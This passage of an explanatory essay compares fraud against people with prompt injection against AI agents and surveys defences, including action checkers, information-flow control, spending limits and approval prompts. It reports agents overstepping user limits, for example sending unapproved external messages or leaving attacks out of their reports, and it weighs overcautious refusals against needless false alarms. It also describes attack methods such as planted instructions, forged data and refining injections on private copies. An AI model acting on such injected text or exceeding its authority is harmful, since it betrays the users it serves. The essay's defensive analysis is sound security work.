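A more direct test would start with runs in which the agent expressed a doubt and then complied. Researchers could return to the moment just after the doubt and let the model continue 100 times, then delete the doubt and do the same again. If the agent complied 60 times with the doubt and 90 times without it, the doubt reduced compliance but often failed to prevent it. If it complied 90 times either way, the doubt probably made no difference. Deleting a sentence might make the rest of the reasoning disjointed, so the researchers should also try deleting an unrelated sentence of the same length.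 Nobody can replay Cowles's phone call with one thought removed, but this experiment would be fairly cheap to run on an AI agent.

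## What the human evidence suggests for designing AI agents, and where it fails

AI agents sometimes miss a deception, and sometimes flag it but act anyway, so a developer can't rely on an agent's doubts to prevent harm. Employers have a similar problem with their staff. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends giving an agent the controls a human would have in the same job. How far this helps depends on why people comply, because AI agents have equivalents of only some human motives.

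### Gambles and limits on losses

The man who sent £12 to claim a £5,800 prize risked little compared with what he hoped to win. An agent has no use for a prize, but its developers could accidentally give it similar incentives. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks and rarely penalises it for causing harm, acting on a doubtful instruction will usually increase its reward. In the compliance threshold, G (the reward for finishing) is then large and L (the expected penalty for harm) is close to zero. Tests of agents so far don't show whether any model weighs gains and losses this way.

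A developer can limit the damage from an agent's mistake, however likely the mistake is. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the employer's software limits how much the worker can refund, even if the worker believes the lie.

A limit on what an agent can pay out without approval has to apply to the total as well as to each payment. If an agent can refund £50 without approval, an attacker who finds a story that works and repeats it from 1,000 accounts will collect £50,000.

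### The cost of saying no

Participants in the lottery experiments took a worse prize because rejecting an adviser's suggestion felt awkward. An agent may feel no awkwardness, but training can still discourage it from refusing. If training counts every unfinished task as a failure, an agent that stops to ask a sensible question scores no better than one that does nothing.

Rewarding every refusal would be no better, since an agent could then look safe by never acting. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that separately counts runs in which an assistant asked an unnecessary question or didn't take a step the user had clearly allowed. Developers could also separate needed from needless caution in training, by rewarding an agent for questioning an approval it can't trace and penalising it for questioning one the user just gave.

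What an agent can do after one of its actions is blocked also matters. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to check each action an agent proposed. The checker received the user's request and a summary of earlier actions, but not the emails or web pages, so an attacker couldn't address it directly. Attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time. But when the checker only blocked suspicious actions, the agent completed the user's own task in 13% of runs with planted instructions. When the checker explained the problem and let the agent try once more, this rose to 67%.

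### Authority and familiar senders

Like the McDonald's rule against searching anyone, a limit on an agent can apply whoever is asking.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested one such limit on 100 email threads. In each, a colleague who was not lying asked the agent to do an internal job the user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and to send an outsider a message the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude sent none, while GPT-5.2 still sent them in 12% of threads. The written rule helped a great deal, but a mail program that blocks external messages without approval would be safer.

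In another of their experiments, claims of authority mattered surprisingly little. The user asked only for a summary of some emails. Llama 3.3 sent an unauthorised reply 54% of the time when an email claimed that the assistant had permission, and 50% of the time when it didn't. This looks more like a general failure to stay within the user's limits than obedience to authority. A version trained to resist prompt injection did worse, sending replies 88% of the time with the claim and 85% without it.

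Misplaced trust in a familiar name should be easier to guard against in an agent than in a person, because software can check the account behind every message, which few busy employees do. This check won't help if an attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

Familiarity can also protect an agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios where a user let someone else request certain kinds of work from an agent, and that person asked for something outside those limits. Three models complied 30% to 36% of the time when this was the person's first request. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rates fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for the other two. The researchers point out that an attacker could exploit this by shaping the early exchanges, much as a romance fraudster spends weeks establishing what is normal.

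### Reassurance that comes from the attacker

The Arup employee put aside a justified suspicion after a video meeting that the fraudsters had staged. Evidence supplied by the person making a request therefore shouldn't count in the request's favour until someone has checked it. People find this rule hard to follow during a conversation, but software can enforce it.

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's payments, messages and other consequential actions before they happen. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill, and the bill says that "per compliance policy" a service charge must also go to another account. If the agent has never looked up such a policy, the program marks the phrase as unsupported. The agent can still read the phrase but can't use it to justify a payment, so the program blocks the transfer and tells the agent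 what to verify. Deleting unsupported text instead made the agent less useful, because much of that text was harmless.

The researchers compared ARGUS with other defences on 320 attacks written to fit the task. The last column shows how often each defence blocked something when there was no attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks with a needless block |
|---|---|---|---|
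| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | – |
| Tell the agent not to follow instructions in outside text | 33.1% | 90.0% | – |
| Allow only the tools the user's request seems to need | 8.8% | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Rerun the task with the user's request hidden and compare the actions (MELON) | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% |

A warning at the top of an email cut employees' clicks by more than half, but telling the agent to be careful didn't help. An agent may need the warning later, when it decides what to do. That would fit the experiment in which inserting a passage into a model's reasoning at every step stopped most attacks.

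ARGUS has the best balance in the table, but the benchmark contains only 40 different tasks, so the apparent loss of usefulness from ARGUS amounts to about two tasks. Even failed attacks did damage. When planted instructions were present, the agent completed only 34% of its users' tasks with ARGUS and 38% without it. When people who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote the attacks, the success rate rose only to 5.9%. However, they settled on each rewrite before the final test, while a determined attacker would keep trying.

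### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

ARGUS still depends on models to judge which text is supported. A stricter approach, proposed in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), avoids that judgement by making untrusted text unable to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. It then doesn't matter how persuasive the text is, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also notes.

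One of their examples is an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If a single agent reads all the files, instructions in one malicious file can lead it to send everything to an attacker. Instead, a separate model with no access to email can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is then mistaken for an invoice.

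*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which applies the idea more generally. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose a user wants an agent to add a meeting to the calendar if someone has requested one by email. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the email and answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, it extracts the time and the names, and the software puts them in the calendar without showing them to the planning model. The planning model can read the email itself, but it then loses permission for actions such as making payments.

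Restricting an agent's actions based on where text came from is the clearest way to let suspicion change what the agent can do, although this rule is fixed and doesn't depend on the agent suspecting anything. A developer could add a similar rule for doubts the agent writes down. If it calls an email suspicious, it could keep reading but couldn't send anything outside the company until someone cleared the email.

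FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, where 152 had succeeded against an unprotected agent. With the model GPT-4o, it also made the agent much less useful:

| Tasks | Completed by an unprotected agent | Completed with FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 48% |

Many of the failures were by design. If a user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill described in it, FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted. Some failures occurred because the model handled hidden text poorly, and a stronger model, o1, raised completion of the travel tasks to 68%. Better models should therefore fail fewer tasks, but they can't complete the ones the rule itself blocks.

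Planning in advance reduces performance more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they usually need to see each page before choosing the next click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. Planted instructions couldn't add steps, but the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also still exploit steps already in the plan. If the plan included closing any cookie notice, an attacker could disguise an advertisement as one and get the agent to click on it.

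An agent that ignores planted instructions can still be misled by forged data, just as a finance clerk who refuses all orders from strangers can still pay a forged invoice. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that planted instructions almost never worked on the agent it tested, while forged data worked 49.1% of the time. Separating the planning model from untrusted text reduced this only to 25.0%, because the model that read the text extracted the wrong values.

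Published tests may also make strict designs look more useful than they are. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, note that only six of the 97 tasks used to test FIDES require an agent to change its plan or permissions partway through. Real work often requires such changes, for example when a program turns out to be missing. Some newer designs let developers choose how much usefulness to give up for security. In *Twin Agent* (2026), an agent that reads untrusted text can pass only short hints to the agent that acts, and allowing longer hints makes the system more useful but less secure.

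### Asking and telling the user

Many agents ask their user before doing anything important, which works only if the user reads the question. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that people are careless. In a more direct test, summarised by Hyrax, 1,053 paid testers saw requests that included a planted dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands and did not get worse over time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but it fits what banks have found about customers who click past warnings.

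Agents should therefore ask less often, and about things worth reading. In an example from Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues' *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), an agent handling an email that contains ten jobs can ask the user to approve each job, or ask once whether to trust the email. Their agent could choose between the two and planned its work to avoid needless requests. With one model, it needed about a third as many approvals as an agent that asked before every consequential action. It completed 59% of tasks without asking anything, compared with 24%.

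If an agent asks once for approval of ten actions, one careless answer authorises all ten. But people may pay more attention to a larger question. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans their agents propose, compared with 3% of individual requests.

An agent should also tell its user about suspicious messages, whether or not it acted on them. Employees who fall for phishing often hide it because they feel stupid or fear punishment. An agent may have neither motive, but it can still leave an attack out of its report because the attacker told it to. A log kept by separate software is more reliable, because the attacker's text can't stop the software from recording a payment.

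### When most alarms are false

It might seem safest for an agent to refuse whenever it detects possible manipulation. Suppose that 1 message in 1,000 is manipulative, and that a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
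| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged messages, or 1.9%, are manipulative. An agent that refused them all would turn away about 53 honest messages for every attack it stopped. Its user would probably switch the detector off. *CommandSans* (2025) makes the same objection to aggressive filters, because nearly all real traffic is harmless.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few attacks. If a detector caught all 100 manipulative messages, only 2% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 95 but flagged only 0.4% of honest messages, 19% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic's checker of agent actions has a 0.4% false-alarm rate, according to Backslash Security, though it missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

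Manipulation can be far rarer than in this example. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found planted instructions on about 11,700 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses, or roughly 1 in 100,000. At that rate, about 1 in 5,000 of the original detector's alarms would be correct. When Google scanned web pages for planted instructions, many of its false alarms came from articles explaining prompt injection. Detectors can also be much worse than the one in the example. Two that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested did little better than guessing at telling emails that falsely claimed permission from ordinary ones.

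A flag is still useful if the response depends on what is at stake. Suppose interrupting the user to confirm a payment takes £1 worth of their time. The table shows the expected loss from paying without asking.

| Payment | If flagged | If not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 37p | 0.1p |
| £5,000 | £93 | 26p |
| £1 million | £18,700 | £53 |

The agent should pay the £20 without asking, even if the detector flags the message. It should ask about the £5,000 only after a flag, and about the £1 million every time. The largest payments should also require an independent check, as they do under a company's call-back rule. For example, the agent could look up the payee in the company's own records.

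The agent should be stricter than the table suggests, because fraudsters are more likely to ask for £1 million than for £20, and they write their messages to get past detectors. Losses can also go beyond money, since a £20 payment that reveals a home address to a stalker could do enormous harm.

How much evidence an agent needs before acting should also depend on whether it can undo the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a 2026 review, describes systems that save an agent's working state before it acts and can restore that state within milliseconds. If an agent works on a copy of a file, it can follow a doubtful suggestion and undo the result. No such system can recall an email after someone has read it, so an agent should need more evidence before sending one.

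### Acting on a request that is probably false

Sometimes an agent should act even though it thinks a message is probably a hoax. Imagine an agent that manages a house while its owner is on a flight. A message from an unknown number says that water is coming through the neighbour's ceiling and asks the agent to shut off the supply. The agent puts the chance that this is true at 5%. Closing the valve needlessly would cause £10 of inconvenience, and closing it during a real leak would save £5,000. The compliance threshold is

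10 / (5,000 + 10) ≈ 0.2%

so the agent should close the valve, tell the owner, and open it again if a neighbour it can reach independently says there is no leak.

Fraudsters also invent emergencies, but unlike in Cowles's case, the owner can estimate the damage from a leak in advance, so the stranger can't raise the stakes with a more frightening claim. Also, if the agent acts on a false message, the worst result is a few hours without water. If the message also asked for the door code, the agent should refuse that part, because letting a thief in can't be undone.

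The agent can often deal with a possible emergency without doing what the message asks. If someone claims that thieves are emptying the owner's bank account and the money must move to a "safe account", the agent can freeze the card and contact the bank. This protects the owner from a real theft without giving anything to a fraudster who made up the story.

An attacker could abuse even this policy by sending a false alarm every day until the card became useless. After a few false alarms, the agent should lower its estimate that the next is genuine, and the owner may want to limit how often it can freeze the card without asking. The harm a precaution can do also depends on the setting. Shutting off the water is a nuisance in an empty house but could be dangerous in a hospital.

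### Whether agents will always be open to such appeals

An agent that can't tell forged requests from genuine ones must accept some forgeries or reject some genuine requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this also applies to appeals to the user's interests. They imagine an email asking an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but if it is false, the appeal is the attack, and the agent can't tell from the email which is the case.

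If the agent confirms such meetings 70% of the time, it accepts 70% of the false appeals and rejects 30% of the true ones. Confirming only 10% of the time means it accepts just 10% of the false appeals but rejects 90% of the true ones, and a more intelligent model would face the same choice.

An agent could get more information by looking up the client in company records, asking the user, or requiring a digital signature. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but argue that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. For example, a signature proves who sent the email, but not that the client is impatient.

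Developers can also accept that some deceptions will succeed and try to ensure that those do little harm. For example, an agent could confirm meetings on weak evidence, since an unnecessary meeting is a small loss, but require a strong check before sending payments or private files. This doesn't work when the only useful response is urgent and irreversible and nobody is available to check.

Xiang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They think even a perfect model would need human help with ambiguous requests, such as a web page's recommendation to install a software package. But people also often follow online instructions without checking them, so passing the decision to a user helps only if the user knows more than the agent or can find out.

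### Where people are a poor guide

The Decoder, a technology news site, objects to comparing prompt injection with scams, arguing that scammers exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. This is a good objection to explaining an agent's behaviour with human psychology, but a weaker one to borrowing safeguards, because a spending limit works the same way whether a scammer exploited a person's loneliness or an agent misread the source of an instruction.

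Safeguards that rely on people's feelings are less likely to work for AI agents. Romance fraud victims may pay to keep a relationship, and people who have lost money may stay silent out of shame. Tests of agents have not shown that they have such motives, even if they can write convincingly about them. Holding a payment for 72 hours gives a frightened customer time to calm down and talk to a friend. The same delay helps an agent only if someone uses it to check the messages, because rereading them three days later gives the agent no new information.

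Human compliance rates, such as the share of students who handed over their phones or of Milgram's volunteers who went to the maximum shock, don't predict how often an agent will obey a forged email either. Agents' rates differ greatly even between models given the same task, as with the 6% and 65% for unapproved messages, so developers have to test the agent they plan to use.

The largest difference is how often an attacker can try. A fraudster who makes a mistake on the phone can't start the call over, and the victim may hang up and warn others. Someone attacking an agent can often practice on a private copy, change a sentence after each refusal, and send only the version that works. That version may work on every other copy, and even on different models. Emails that an attacking model had refined against Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded unchanged 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini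 3 Pro.

A short test therefore gives little assurance. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, five of the six assistants followed none of the six planted instructions they encountered. With so few trials, each one's true failure rate could still be as high as 39%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those tested. OpenAI also notes that a browsing agent can encounter hostile text almost anywhere, including calendar invitations and shared documents.

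Identical copies also help the defender. A developer who learns of a successful attack can replay it, test a remedy thousands of times and update every copy, whereas a bank has to warn its customers one at a time, and they may forget the warning. The update may stop only the reported attack, so the developer still needs limits that hold when another attack succeeds.
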